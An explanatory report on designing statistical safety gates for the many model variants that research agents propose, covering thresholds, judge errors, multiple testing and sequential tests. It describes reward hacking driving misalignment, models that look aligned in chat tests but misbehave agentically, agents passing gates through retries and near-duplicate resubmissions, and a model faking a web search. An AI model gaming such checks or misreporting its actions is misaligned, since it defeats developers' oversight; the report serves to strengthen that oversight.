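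Developers are unlikely to train a model on bad medical advice by mistake. They could much more easily give it a flawed reward, and an agent that proposes hundreds of reward changes will presumably produce some flawed ones. Domingues and colleagues list reward hacking among the known causes of emergent misalignment, both on harmless tasks and in production reinforcement learning. Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of the production result, so it is unclear how readily reward hacking would cause misalignment elsewhere.

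Attempts to repair the damage can also hide it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a case in which further safety training on chat-style prompts made a model look aligned in chat tests, but it still misbehaved on agentic tasks. That model would have passed a regression suite of only chat prompts.

### Safety training that strengthens a fault

A change meant to make a model more reliable can also make it less safe. Consistency training teaches a model to respond the same way when a question is rephrased or repeated, usually by training it on its own outputs. Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven versions of it in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. Across 602 runs, they fine-tuned open models to have a particular fault, applied consistency training, and measured the fault again.

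Only 25% of the 174 runs on sycophantic models reduced sycophancy. One version trains the model so that its internal state on a prompt with a misleading cue, such as a user's wrong answer, matches its state on the same prompt without the cue. It raised sycophancy by an average of 18.8 percentage points but reduced reward hacking in all 20 runs, by an average of 55.2 points. A suite that tested only for reward hacking would have shown a large improvement.

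Africa and Mani's explanation is that the sycophantic models often gave sycophantic answers even to the clean prompts, so the training reinforced the fault. Reward hacking took many forms and was easier to remove with further training. Earlier safety training helped. On average, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in Llama base models but hardly changed in the versions already trained to follow instructions.

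Africa and Mani also ran StrongREJECT, a test of compliance with harmful requests that none of the training targeted. The average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs. That count exaggerates the problem because a model that starts so close to zero has little room to improve. Still, chance is unlikely to explain such a large rise in the average. This is evidence of a frequent, moderate loss of safety, but the models had deliberately implanted faults, so the frequency may not carry over to normal development.

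### The same recipe with a different seed

A number called the seed determines the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples. Two runs of the same recipe with different seeds produce different weights, so they can score differently on safety tests. A gate should attribute a drop in safety to a recipe change only if the drop is larger than this variation between seeds.

Fraser and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset with five random seeds. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with 1 billion weights carried out 73% of the 440 unsafe instructions with one seed and 82% with another. Some of that difference came from random word choice during the test, which alone could spread five such scores over four or five percentage points.

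*The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that models with fixed weights switched between refusing and complying on 19.4% of prompts at a normal level of randomness and on 7.8% at the lowest level. Testing each prompt once misclassified 7.6% of prompts. Sampling more answers per prompt reduces this error but not the variation between training seeds, which a developer can measure only by training again with a different seed.

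Some tests are much more sensitive to the random seed than others. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025), the variances in accuracy across five seeds correspond to a standard deviation of about 4.3 points on one language task and under 0.3 on another. Developers would therefore need to measure seed variation separately for each safety test.

How to interpret variation between seeds depends on what the gate is used for. If it is used to decide whether to keep a particular set of weights, a bad result counts even if an unlucky seed caused it, because that model is less safe. If it is used to decide whether to adopt a recipe and run it again on a larger model, a single result may reflect the seed more than the recipe. Domingues and colleagues used one seed for each of their 104 runs, so small differences between their models may be due to chance, though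 chance is very unlikely to explain a result like Ministral's.

### The missing figure for frontier models

Searches found no published figure for how often proposed recipe changes make a frontier model unacceptably less safe. Studies of public models don't provide one either. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) covers fine-tuned models from Hugging Face, a large public repository, but its selection favoured well-documented models and included some built to remove refusals. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the Instruct version had the lowest unsafe rate of twelve variants of the open model OLMo 3. Those variants are released models from different stages of training, whereas a research gate has to screen every proposed change, including the bad ones.

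The rate at a large developer could well be lower than in the open-model experiments. When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, the model became less harmful, and they suspect OpenAI had added safeguards behind the scenes. In the week-long runs by Chen and colleagues, the gate against losses on any safety dimension also rarely triggered, but those agents were trying to improve safety, which an agent trying to improve a model's programming would not be doing.

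The rate of severe safety losses is harder to estimate because they are rare. If a share p of variants has a severe loss, the chance of finding none among n independent variants is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 ÷ n. A developer who found no severe loss in 235 variants, using tests that would have caught every one, could rule out only rates above about 1.3% with 95% confidence. At that rate, a project with 1,601 variants would contain about 20 with severe losses. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 variants with no severe loss, and more if many of them used the same technique, as in the 1,601-method study.

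Developers have not published their own counts, so a range is more defensible than a single number. It is plausible that 5% to 30% of variants cause small safety losses, depending on the training method and the margin. In ordinary development, probably fewer than 1% cause severe losses, but that is a guess, and one badly designed reward could make the rate far higher within a single run.

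## Setting a pass threshold for a single variant

Developers can choose how strict a gate is, although they can't control the base rate. A seemingly strict threshold can still let bad variants through if the test is small or noisy, so the form of the rule matters as much as the threshold value.

### Absolute limits, baselines and margins

With an absolute limit, a variant passes if it fails on fewer than, say, 3% of harmful prompts, regardless of how often the baseline fails. The rule is easy to explain, and the standard stays the same as models change. But if the baseline fails on 0.5% of prompts, a variant that fails on 2.9% still passes, although it fails almost six times as often.

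Comparing a variant with the baseline can catch that kind of decline. Such a gate usually rejects a variant only if it scores significantly worse than the baseline, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce such a large drop. The capability gate in the 1,601-method study worked this way. A comparison with a margin instead accepts a variant only if the results rule out a loss larger than the developer will tolerate.

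Each metric needs its own margin. A fall from 70% to 68% on school mathematics is minor, but a rise from 1% to 3% in compliance with harmful requests means 20,000 more harmful answers for every million such requests. The right margin depends on how bad the failure is, how often users will trigger it, and what the developer gains in return, so no formula can set it.

### Who has to prove what

Suppose the baseline and a variant each answer 200 questions, and the baseline scores 70% with a 95% confidence interval of about ±6.35 points. If the variant's interval is equally wide, the intervals stop overlapping only when the variant scores about 12.7 points lower. A gate that rejects variants only when the intervals don't overlap would pass about three in four variants whose true score is 10 points below the baseline's.

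With 100 questions, the variant would have to score 18 points lower before the gate rejected it, but with 2,000, only 4 points lower. So "pass unless harm is shown" makes it easier to pass with a small, noisy test, whether or not anyone intends this. A team that halves its test set to save money also loosens the gate without changing the written rule.

A non-inferiority test, which researchers also use to compare new drugs with existing ones, reverses the burden of proof, so the variant passes only if the data rule out a loss larger than the margin. With a 2-point margin and a one-sided 5% level, a variant that is truly 2 points worse passes at most 5% of the time. On 200 questions, the allowance for chance is about 7.5 points, so the variant would have to outscore the baseline by about 5.5 points to pass. An equally good variant would do so only about 11% of the time, which gives the developer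 a strong incentive to run a larger test.

The number of questions needed for each model is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × v ÷ m²

Here m is the margin, and v is the variance of the difference between the two models' scores on one question. We use z₁ = 1.645 for a one-sided 5% level and z₂ = 0.842 for 80% power, so an equally good variant passes 80% of the time. If the models answer different questions and both score 70%, v is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.42. A 2-point margin then requires about 6,500 questions per model.

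Giving both models the same questions can greatly reduce this number, because a hard question is usually hard for both. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends analysing the difference on each question and calls the gain in precision "free". If the models disagree on 20% of the questions and each wins half of those, v falls to 0.20 and the developer needs about 3,100 questions. At 10% disagreement, about 1,550 are enough.

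The saving is smaller when answers vary at random. If the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, two copies of the same model, each answering once, would disagree on a third of them. Using the same questions then reduces the variance by only a third, and the developer also has to collect several answers to each question.

### A gate with 500 prompts

The same trade-off applies to absolute limits. Suppose a gate tests each variant on 500 harmful prompts and passes variants that fail on 15 or fewer (3%). Suppose also that the developer considers a true failure rate of 2% acceptable and 4% unacceptable. The table shows the chance of passing under this rule and two alternatives, assuming the prompts are independent and the grading is perfect.

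| True failure rate | 500 prompts, at most 15 failures | 500 prompts, at most 12 failures | 1,000 prompts, at most 30 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 95% | 79% | 99% |
| 3% | 57% | 26% | 55% |
| 4% | 15% | 4% | 6% |
| 5% | 2% | under 1% | under 1% |

The original gate wrongly rejects about 5% of variants with a 2% failure rate and wrongly passes about 15% of those with a 4% rate. Lowering the limit to 12 cuts false passes to 4% but raises false rejections to 21%; only the larger test reduces both errors.

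A result of 15 failures meets the 3% limit, but it rules out only true failure rates above about 4.6%, with 95% confidence. A developer who wants evidence that the rate is below 4% has to set the limit at 12 failures and accept that many good variants will fail the test.

### Failures too rare to count

For the worst failures, even a rate of one in a thousand may be too high, and most tests will find no such failures. The rule of three, which gives a bound of 3 ÷ n when n variants all pass, also applies when one model passes n independent trials. Passing all 500 prompts in a test is therefore compatible with a failure rate of 0.6%. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no failures, or about 47,000 if the developer allows one failure.

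A test that allows no failures in 30,000 trials also rejects many good variants. If the limit is one failure in 10,000 trials, a variant that fails once in 100,000 is ten times safer than required, yet it has about a 26% chance of failing the test. Detecting a change in a rare failure rate is harder still. Ruling out a doubling with 80% power takes roughly 1,200 prompts per model when the baseline rate is 1%, but roughly 120,000 when it is one in 10,000.

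Realistic prompts don't solve this problem. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) rerun real ChatGPT conversations with an unreleased model writing the next reply. They point out that a simulation of a million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%.

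One way round this is to sample from a model that fails more often and then correct for the difference, a technique called importance sampling. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make a deliberately unsafe version of the model under test by adding a fixed pattern to its internal signals. They sample answers from the unsafe version and weight each harmful one by

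(probability that the original model gives this answer) ÷ (probability that the unsafe version gives it)

Suppose the unsafe version gives harmful answers 10% of the time, and the original model is 1,000 times less likely to give each of them. About 50 of 500 samples from the unsafe version will be harmful. Each gets a weight of 0.001, so the original model's estimated rate is 0.05 ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. Sampling the original model 500 times would most likely have produced no harmful answers. Angell and colleagues report that their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

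The estimate is reliable only if the unsafe version fails in the same ways as the original. If the unsafe version rarely produces a type of harmful answer that the original does give, the estimate will usually be too low. The method needs access to the weights, which a developer has. Angell and colleagues tested it only on single questions to small models that don't reason before answering. They compared its estimates with 10,000 samples per question, so they could not directly check estimates far below one in 10,000.

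Their results also show that rewording a request can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion, compared with 1.5 in 1,000 for a paraphrase. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence about other wordings.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) deal with variation between prompts by extrapolating from the worst ones. They estimate the probability that each test prompt produces the harmful behaviour and take the ten highest. After a transformation, these probabilities lie roughly on a straight line against the logarithm of the number of prompts, so they can extend the line to predict the highest probability in a much larger set. Forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000 were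 within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the misuse cases.

That assumes the test prompts come from the same distribution as the prompts in use, and an attacker who adapts to the model can violate this assumption. The forecasts also depend heavily on which ten prompts are the worst in the test set. Jones and colleagues underestimated the risk 34% of the time across all their settings for predicting the worst misuse prompt. In most of these experiments, they used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence as a stand-in for all harmful answers. Angell and colleagues present their method as a replacement for that stand-in.

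A third method needs only the model's answers. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the probability of a rare event by splitting it into steps that are each more common. If one prompt in ten produces a long answer, and one in ten of those answers is very long, then one prompt in a hundred produces a very long answer. Adding steps makes it possible to estimate rarer events. They needed as few as 200 evaluations, but they studied only excessively long and repetitive answers. Their prompts are artificial, and they warn against treating the results as rates in real use.

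None of these methods can reliably enforce a small margin on a rare failure. A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten can't detect a doubling of the failure rate, but it could plausibly detect a rise from one in a million to one in a thousand.

### Noise beyond simple sampling error

The calculations so far treat every test item as independent. Many suites contain groups of related items, such as 25 harmful requests in 20 wordings each, and a model that refuses one wording will often refuse the others. Miller gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44 points, but allowing for the groups raised it to 1.34.

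If the error is three times as large, the test provides about a ninth of the information. A 500-prompt suite that was equally clustered would provide only as much information as about 54 independent prompts. Suites that an agent builds by varying a single bad example are especially prone to this problem. Developers can correct for it by calculating the error from groups of related prompts, and should add new requests before adding new wordings of old ones.

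Random variation between answers is easier to reduce. In an example by Miller where the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, asking each question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, and asking it four times halves it. More repeats can't cut the variance by more than two thirds in total, because the rest comes from the choice of questions, so repeated answers can't substitute for a broader suite.

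Miller advises against turning down the randomness of the model's answers, because this changes the behaviour under test. Angell and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next word. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request at a normal level of randomness, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Some of that increase may come from the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one for 63% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

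A test can also give the wrong answer because of which prompts it uses, even if it uses many. Williams and colleagues studied categories of misbehaviour whose rate in real use changed by at least half between models. Tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, while replaying ordinary conversations predicted it 92% of the time. Even so, the forecast for one behaviour, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

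They also found that misbehaviour rates often varied more over the life of one model than between successive models, although changes to the model's instructions may explain part of this. A gate should therefore test the baseline and the variant on the same prompts, with the same tools and settings, rather than compare the variant with a score stored months earlier.

### Correcting for an unreliable judge

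An LLM judge's sensitivity is the probability that it flags a harmful answer, and its specificity is the probability that it passes a harmless one. Suppose a variant gives harmful answers to 2% of prompts, and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%. The judge correctly flags 1.8% of all answers and wrongly flags another 1.96%, so the measured failure rate is 3.76%. With this judge, the variant's chance of passing the 500-prompt gate drops from 95% to about 22%.

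Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a standard correction from medical testing:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is 0.0176 ÷ 0.88, which gives the correct 2%.

Developers have to estimate the judge's error rates from human-labelled answers, which adds uncertainty. If they estimate the specificity from 200 harmless answers, that step alone adds about 2.2 percentage points of uncertainty either way. The corrected rate could then be anywhere from zero to a little over 4%, so the gate could no longer distinguish the acceptable variant from the unacceptable one. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot sample first, then using the remaining labels where they reduce the uncertainty most, which at low failure rates means on harmless answers.

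If a judge has the same error rates for both models that a gate compares, its errors shrink the measured difference to the true difference multiplied by (sensitivity + specificity − 1). A 2-point loss would appear as 1.76 points with the judge above, and as 0.8 points with a poor judge for which this factor is 0.4. A gate that used the poor judge's uncorrected scores would therefore allow a much larger loss than its stated margin.

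The error rates may also differ between models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had LLM judges grade two models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, the factor was 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.53 on the other's. Using the same correction for both models can produce a confident estimate of their difference with the wrong sign, as it did in one of Fiedler's comparisons. Lee and colleagues' method can stay accurate when the mix of answers changes, but only if the judge's errors depend solely on whether an answer is right.

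Fiedler's models differed from each other much more than a variant usually differs from its baseline, and the task was to grade correctness, not safety. But a recipe change that makes answers longer or more cautious could still alter the judge's error rates. If the judge's specificity fell from 98% to 97% for the variant only, the variant's measured failure rate would rise by about one percentage point even if its behaviour hadn't changed. Fiedler recommends estimating the judge's error rates separately for each model, but doing so for hundreds of variants would take a lot of labelling.

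### Many metrics, and one that must never fall

When safety metrics are averaged, a gain on one can offset a loss on another. If nine metrics improve by 1 point and the tenth falls by 9, the average doesn't change. The geometric mean that Chen and colleagues used prevents this but requires a gain on every benchmark, whereas a variant meant to improve programming only has to maintain its safety scores.

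Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, propose a rule that fits this case better. They set a margin for each metric and accept an update only if it is non-inferior on every metric and superior on at least one. For a research variant, the improved metric could be the capability the agent was working on.

Requiring a variant to pass on every metric limits false passes. A variant that has lost more than the margin on any metric has at most a 5% chance of passing that metric's test, so it has at most a 5% chance of passing them all. The requirement also causes more false rejections. If a gate has ten independent metrics with 80% power each, an equally good variant passes all ten only about 11% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% requires about 98% power on each metric, which in the earlier example increases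 the number of questions per model for each metric from 6,500 to about 14,000.

If a gate instead passes variants unless harm is shown, adding metrics increases false rejections. With ten independent metrics and a 2.5% false alarm rate on each, the gate rejects about 22% of unchanged variants. The usual remedy is to require stronger evidence of harm on each metric, but then adding an eleventh metric makes harm on the other ten harder to detect.

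Developers may want one metric, such as refusing to help with biological weapons, never to fall, but no finite test can enforce that. If the gate rejects every measured drop, it rejects an unchanged variant up to half the time. If it uses a non-inferiority test with a margin of zero, a variant passes only when the test shows that it is better, and an unchanged one passes only 5% of the time. It is more practical to give that metric its own, much larger test with an absolute limit, such as no failures in 30,000 trials, and to reject any variant that exceeds the limit, regardless of its other scores. The developer still has to decide what failure rate is low enough.

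## Screening thousands of variants: false passes, retries and picking the best

Suppose the 500-prompt gate, which allows 15 failures, screens 1,000 variants. Of these, 950 have an acceptable failure rate of 2% and 50 have an unacceptable rate of 4%. About 905 of the acceptable variants pass, along with 7 or 8 of the unacceptable ones, which each have a 15% chance of passing. The developer has about 913 accepted variants, and the chance that all of them are acceptable is about 0.03%.

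### What a pass is worth

The share of accepted variants that are unacceptable is

b × f ÷ (b × f + (1 − b) × a)

Here b is the base rate of unacceptable variants, f is the chance that an unacceptable variant passes, and a is the chance that an acceptable one passes. If f is 15% and a is 95%, unacceptable variants make up 0.8% of those that pass when the base rate is 5%, 0.2% when it is 1%, and about 6% when it is 30%. At a 30% base rate, 1,000 variants would produce 45 false passes.

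A pass divides the odds that a variant is unacceptable by a ÷ f, whatever the base rate. For this gate, a ÷ f is a little over six. When unacceptable variants are uncommon, halving the base rate helps about as much as halving the false-pass rate. A developer may find it easier to stop agents from proposing risky changes than to double the size of the test.

Real variants have a range of failure rates. A variant with a true failure rate of 3.5% is over the gate's 3% limit but passes about a third of the time, whereas one at 5% rarely passes. The number of false passes therefore depends heavily on how many variants are just over the limit.

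### Retries and near-duplicates

If an agent may resubmit a rejected variant and the gate draws new prompts each time, an unacceptable variant with probability f of passing one attempt has a 1 − (1 − f)ᵏ chance of passing at least once in k attempts. If f is 15%, that chance is about 39% within three attempts and 80% within ten. Retries help less if the gate reuses the same prompts, because only the randomness in the answers and the grading changes.

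Extra testing is harmful only when a lucky result can replace an unlucky one. With two attempts, an unacceptable variant has a 28% chance of passing at least once. If the developer always runs both tests and allows at most 30 failures across the combined 1,000 prompts, the variant's chance of passing drops to 6%.

A ban on resubmitting the same weights, like the one in the August 2026 study, doesn't close this loophole. An agent can change the random seed or raise the learning rate slightly and submit the result as a new variant. Its true failure rate will probably be almost the same, but the gate will take a new measurement. Agents that build on each other's code, like those Chen and colleagues studied, can do this without intending to cheat.

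If ten near-duplicate variants each have a 4% failure rate, there is about an 80% chance that the gate accepts at least one of them. The developer can guard against this by examining the whole family. If the gate rejected nine of ten very similar variants, the tenth one's pass is weak evidence of safety, because the gate would on average reject only one in twenty variants from a family with a 2% failure rate.

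### The best of many noisy scores

Choosing the variant with the highest score biases that score upward, even when every variant gets only one attempt. Suppose 150 variants all have a true score of 50% on a 200-item test. Each measured score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. On average, the highest of the 150 scores will be about 2.6 standard errors too high, or roughly 9 points. The winner would then score about 59% on this test, but most likely about 50% on new questions.

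The bias grows slowly with the number of variants, from about 1.5 standard errors for 10 equally good variants to about 3.2 for 1,000. Quadrupling the number of test questions halves the standard error and therefore the bias.

If the variants really differ, the winner is usually better than average, but its score still exaggerates its lead. When both the true scores and the errors follow bell curves, the share of the lead due to luck is

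noise variance ÷ (noise variance + variance of the true scores)

If the true differences between variants are as large as the noise in their scores, half of the top variant's lead is due to luck. Luck accounts for more of the lead as the true differences shrink, so the problem is worst late in a search, when most proposals are small changes to the same good method.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

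Chatbot Arena is a public ranking in which users give a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. It converts the votes into scores. Developers could test variants privately and publish only the best score. For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected 5,864 comparisons between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They identified 27 private variants from Meta before its Llama 4 release. According to the paper's conference abstract, the developer that tested 27 variants then made one model public in second place.

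To see how much luck could matter, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is within the expected noise. That is right, but a developer can exploit noise of that size by publishing only the higher score.

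The two sides also disagree about how large the advantage is. For identical variants, Singh and colleagues estimate the bias as

(347 ÷ √votes) × √(2 × ln(number of variants))

For 50 identical variants with 3,000 votes each, the formula gives a bias of 17.7 points. This slightly overstates the average maximum, which would be about 14 points under the same assumptions. LMArena reports about 11 points from its own simulation, so the estimates for identical variants are fairly close.

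The study claims larger gains when the variants differ in quality. One summary gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while the detailed simulation gives about 50 points from 20. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators object that these figures depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ, and that finding a truly better variant is part of a benchmark's purpose.

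That objection is largely correct. Singh and colleagues give an example in which the true scores of 50 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points. Using the exact expected value of the highest score, the winner would measure about 47 points above the group's average. Only about 4 of those points would be luck, and the rest would be a real gain on the votes that Arena collects. Testing so many variants is still an unfair advantage if other developers don't know that they can do it, and Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic laboratories. LMArena replies that any developer may submit private variants, subject to capacity.

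Arena can correct this bias because users keep voting after a model's release. If a developer tested more than 10 variants in parallel, LMArena plans to mark the model's score as provisional until the model has 2,000 fresh votes. Adding 2,000 fresh votes to 3,000 old ones would reduce the bias by about 40%, whereas using only the fresh votes would remove it. A fixed safety suite gets no fresh data unless the developer collects it.

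### Why the winner tends to be near the safety limit

An agent that maximises a programming score under a safety limit has an incentive to choose variants close to that limit. If a slightly less cautious version of a variant would program better and still pass the gate, the agent will select it. Reducing caution stops helping only when the gate starts to reject variants. In the week-long runs by Chen and colleagues, the winning variants also only just passed the over-refusal gate.

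The gate is also least reliable near the limit. A variant with a true failure rate of exactly 3% has a 57% chance of passing, so small random variation in the test results decides whether it passes.

This can make the average share of unacceptable variants very misleading. In the 1,000-variant example, fewer than 1% of accepted variants are unacceptable. But suppose the 50 unacceptable variants have the 50 highest programming scores. At least one will almost certainly pass the gate, and a developer who then picks the accepted variant with the highest score will pick an unacceptable one. Most trade-offs between safety and capability will be weaker than that, but even a weak one makes the chosen variant more likely to be unacceptable than a randomly chosen accepted variant.

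### Making the correction limit false passes

Statisticians have several methods for limiting false discoveries when they test many hypotheses. A false discovery occurs when a test wrongly rejects the null hypothesis, which is the claim assumed to be true until the data contradict it. For a safety gate, the null hypothesis should be that the variant is unacceptable, so a discovery is an accepted variant and a false discovery is a false pass. Feng and colleagues set up their approval policies for medical software this way.

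If a gate passes variants unless a test shows harm, its null hypothesis is that the variant is harmless. Corrections for multiple testing then limit false rejections, which makes the gate more lenient. A developer who applies a standard correction for 1,000 tests could therefore let through more unsafe variants than with no correction.

The null hypothesis should be that the variant's failure rate is at least 4%. The p-value is then the chance that a variant with a 4% failure rate would do at least as well as the one under test. It is about 3.6% for 12 failures in 500 prompts and 15% for 15 failures.

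The Bonferroni correction limits the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of even one false pass, by dividing the allowed error by the number of tests. To keep that chance below 5% among 1,000 variants, the developer tests each variant at the 0.005% level. The guarantee holds even if the variants' results are correlated, but the gate may allow only 4 failures in 500 prompts, and almost every acceptable variant fails.

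A less strict option is to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of accepted variants that are unacceptable. The usual method is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts all N p-values from lowest to highest, finds the last position k at which the p-value is no more than k × 5% ÷ N, and accepts every variant up to that position. In the example, this would typically mean allowing 12 failures.

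| Rule for 1,000 variants | Prompts per variant | Failures allowed | Acceptable variants passed, of 950 | Expected false passes, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 500 | 15 | 905 | 7.6 |
| False discovery rate below 5% | 500 | 12 | 754 | 1.8 |
| Family-wise error rate below 5% | 500 | 4 | 27 | under 0.001 |
| Family-wise error rate below 5%, larger test | 1,800 | 41 | about 780 | 0.002 |

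The Bonferroni rule becomes usable with fewer than four times as many prompts, because the required test size grows only slowly with the number of variants. That would still mean 1.8 million prompts in total, and the developer would have to grade several answers to each prompt if it wants repeats.

Limiting the false discovery rate suits a research gate that keeps many variants for further study, because a few bad ones do limited damage there. It is a poor guarantee for a release gate, where a developer deploys one model and needs to know whether that model is safe. A low average share of bad variants among several hundred gives little assurance about the one with the highest capability score.

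### An endless stream of proposals

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure requires all the results at once, and Bonferroni requires the number of tests in advance. But a research agent needs a decision on each variant before it proposes the next, and nobody may know when the project will end. Testing every variant at a fixed 5% significance level does not solve this, because false discoveries keep accumulating, as *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* (2017) points out.

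The simplest solution, alpha-spending, divides a fixed error budget over an unlimited series of tests. With a 5% budget, the developer could test variant number k at a level of 5% ÷ (k × (k + 1)). These levels add up to 5%, so the chance of any false pass stays below 5%. But the levels shrink quickly, from 2.5% for the first variant to 0.045% for the tenth and 0.000005% for the thousandth. To pass a test of 500 prompts, the thousandth variant could fail at most one, and an acceptable variant would do that well only about once in 2,000 tries.

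Alpha-investing avoids this decline by letting the budget grow. *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022) describes a version in which each test uses some of the budget and each accepted variant adds some back. Suppose the budget is 0.05 and the developer allocates 0.01 to a test. The test level is then 0.01 ÷ 1.01, or just under 1%. If the variant fails, the budget drops to 0.04, and if it passes, the budget rises to 0.10. Testing can continue indefinitely as long as the gate keeps accepting variants.

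Alpha-investing gives a weaker guarantee than alpha-spending. In *On Online Control of False Discovery Rate* (2015), Javanmard and Montanari note that the original rule limits only the ratio of expected false discoveries to expected discoveries. They propose two rules, LOND and LORD, that limit the false discovery rate itself. *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016) also considers a stricter target, the probability that the share of false discoveries ever exceeds a chosen threshold.

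Newer methods waste less of the budget. SAFFRON estimates how many of the null hypotheses are true, and ADDIS also discards the least promising results. In simulations by Robertson and colleagues with 1,000 hypotheses, alpha-spending found fewer than 20% of the real effects. SAFFRON found more real effects than the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure when over half of the hypotheses had real effects, as in a project where most variants are acceptable. Without correction, up to 65% of the discoveries were false when only 1% of the hypotheses had real effects.

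These methods have two problems as a safety gate. First, their guarantees for the false discovery rate generally assume independent tests. Variants tested on the same prompts are not independent, because an easy set of prompts helps all of them. Second, the budget grows with every acceptance, and Robertson and colleagues show that some methods' test levels can rise above the nominal 5%. An agent that submits a long series of harmless changes could therefore get a lenient test for a risky one, even though the average share of false passes stays within its limit. The developer can prevent this by capping the test level and giving severe failures a separate budget that never grows.

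### Tests that can stop early

Online methods handle a stream of variants, but developers may also want to check one variant's results mid-test. If they check an ordinary test after every 100 prompts and stop as soon as the variant passes, each check gives it another chance to pass by luck. A sequential test accounts for the repeated checks, so developers can stop at any time.

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses one such test to decide whether a variant is better than the current model. The test works like a series of bets against the null hypothesis that the variant is no better. The stake starts at 1. With a betting fraction of one half, it grows by half whenever only the variant answers a question correctly and shrinks by half whenever only the current model does. If the variant is no better, the bets are at best fair, so the stake has at most a 5% chance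 of ever reaching 20. The gate can therefore accept the variant as soon as the stake reaches 20, which takes eight wins in a row, or more wins if there are losses.

To test for non-inferiority instead, the developer adds the margin to each difference before betting. The test can finish quickly when the result is clear, but a variant close to the margin may need more questions than a fixed-size test would use. The developer also has to choose the betting fractions in advance.

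Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, uses this kind of test with a fixed error budget in an agent that modifies a small adapter and the software around an unchanged model. On 52 programming tasks, the full set of mechanisms raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another. Those numbers are too small to show how often the gate would falsely pass a variant. Wu and colleagues point out that Sengupta also does not prove that the combination stays safe when the agent's changes alter the data it is tested on.

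### Confirming the finalists on fresh data

Screening all variants with a modest test and then retesting only the finalists on fresh data requires less testing. Some systems already do the screening. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes two, HarnessX and Self-Harness, that check for observed regressions before they adopt changes to the software around a model.

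Wu and colleagues add a confirmation stage. Their inspiration is the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only once it has proved that the change is useful. They replace the proof with a statistical test:

1. The agent proposes changes and screens them on development data.
2. It selects a candidate, and the system freezes the candidate, the current model and the scoring rule.
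3. The system reserves part of the error budget before anyone sees the confirmation data.
4. The gate tests the candidate on fresh data and adopts it only if it passes.
5. The system records the attempt and the budget spent, even if the candidate failed.

They tried this on a small numerical problem, choosing how finely to divide an interval when calculating an integral. Each of 2,000 simulated runs had 40 rounds. When screening on eight tasks was the only check, 76.5% of the runs adopted at least one change that wasn't an improvement. With confirmation, none of the runs did, though the true rate could still be as high as about 0.2%. Confirmation needed 8.9 times as many evaluations.

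Most of that benefit came from the fresh data, not the shared budget. Confirming each candidate at a fixed 5% level also produced no errors, at slightly lower cost. In separate simulations, the shared budget reduced the share of runs with a false acceptance from 3–4% to about 0.2%, but almost all the errors it prevented were acceptances of changes with no effect. It also rejected more useful changes. One small improvement had a 29% chance of acceptance at the 5% level but under 5% at the stricter level used for the tenth attempt.

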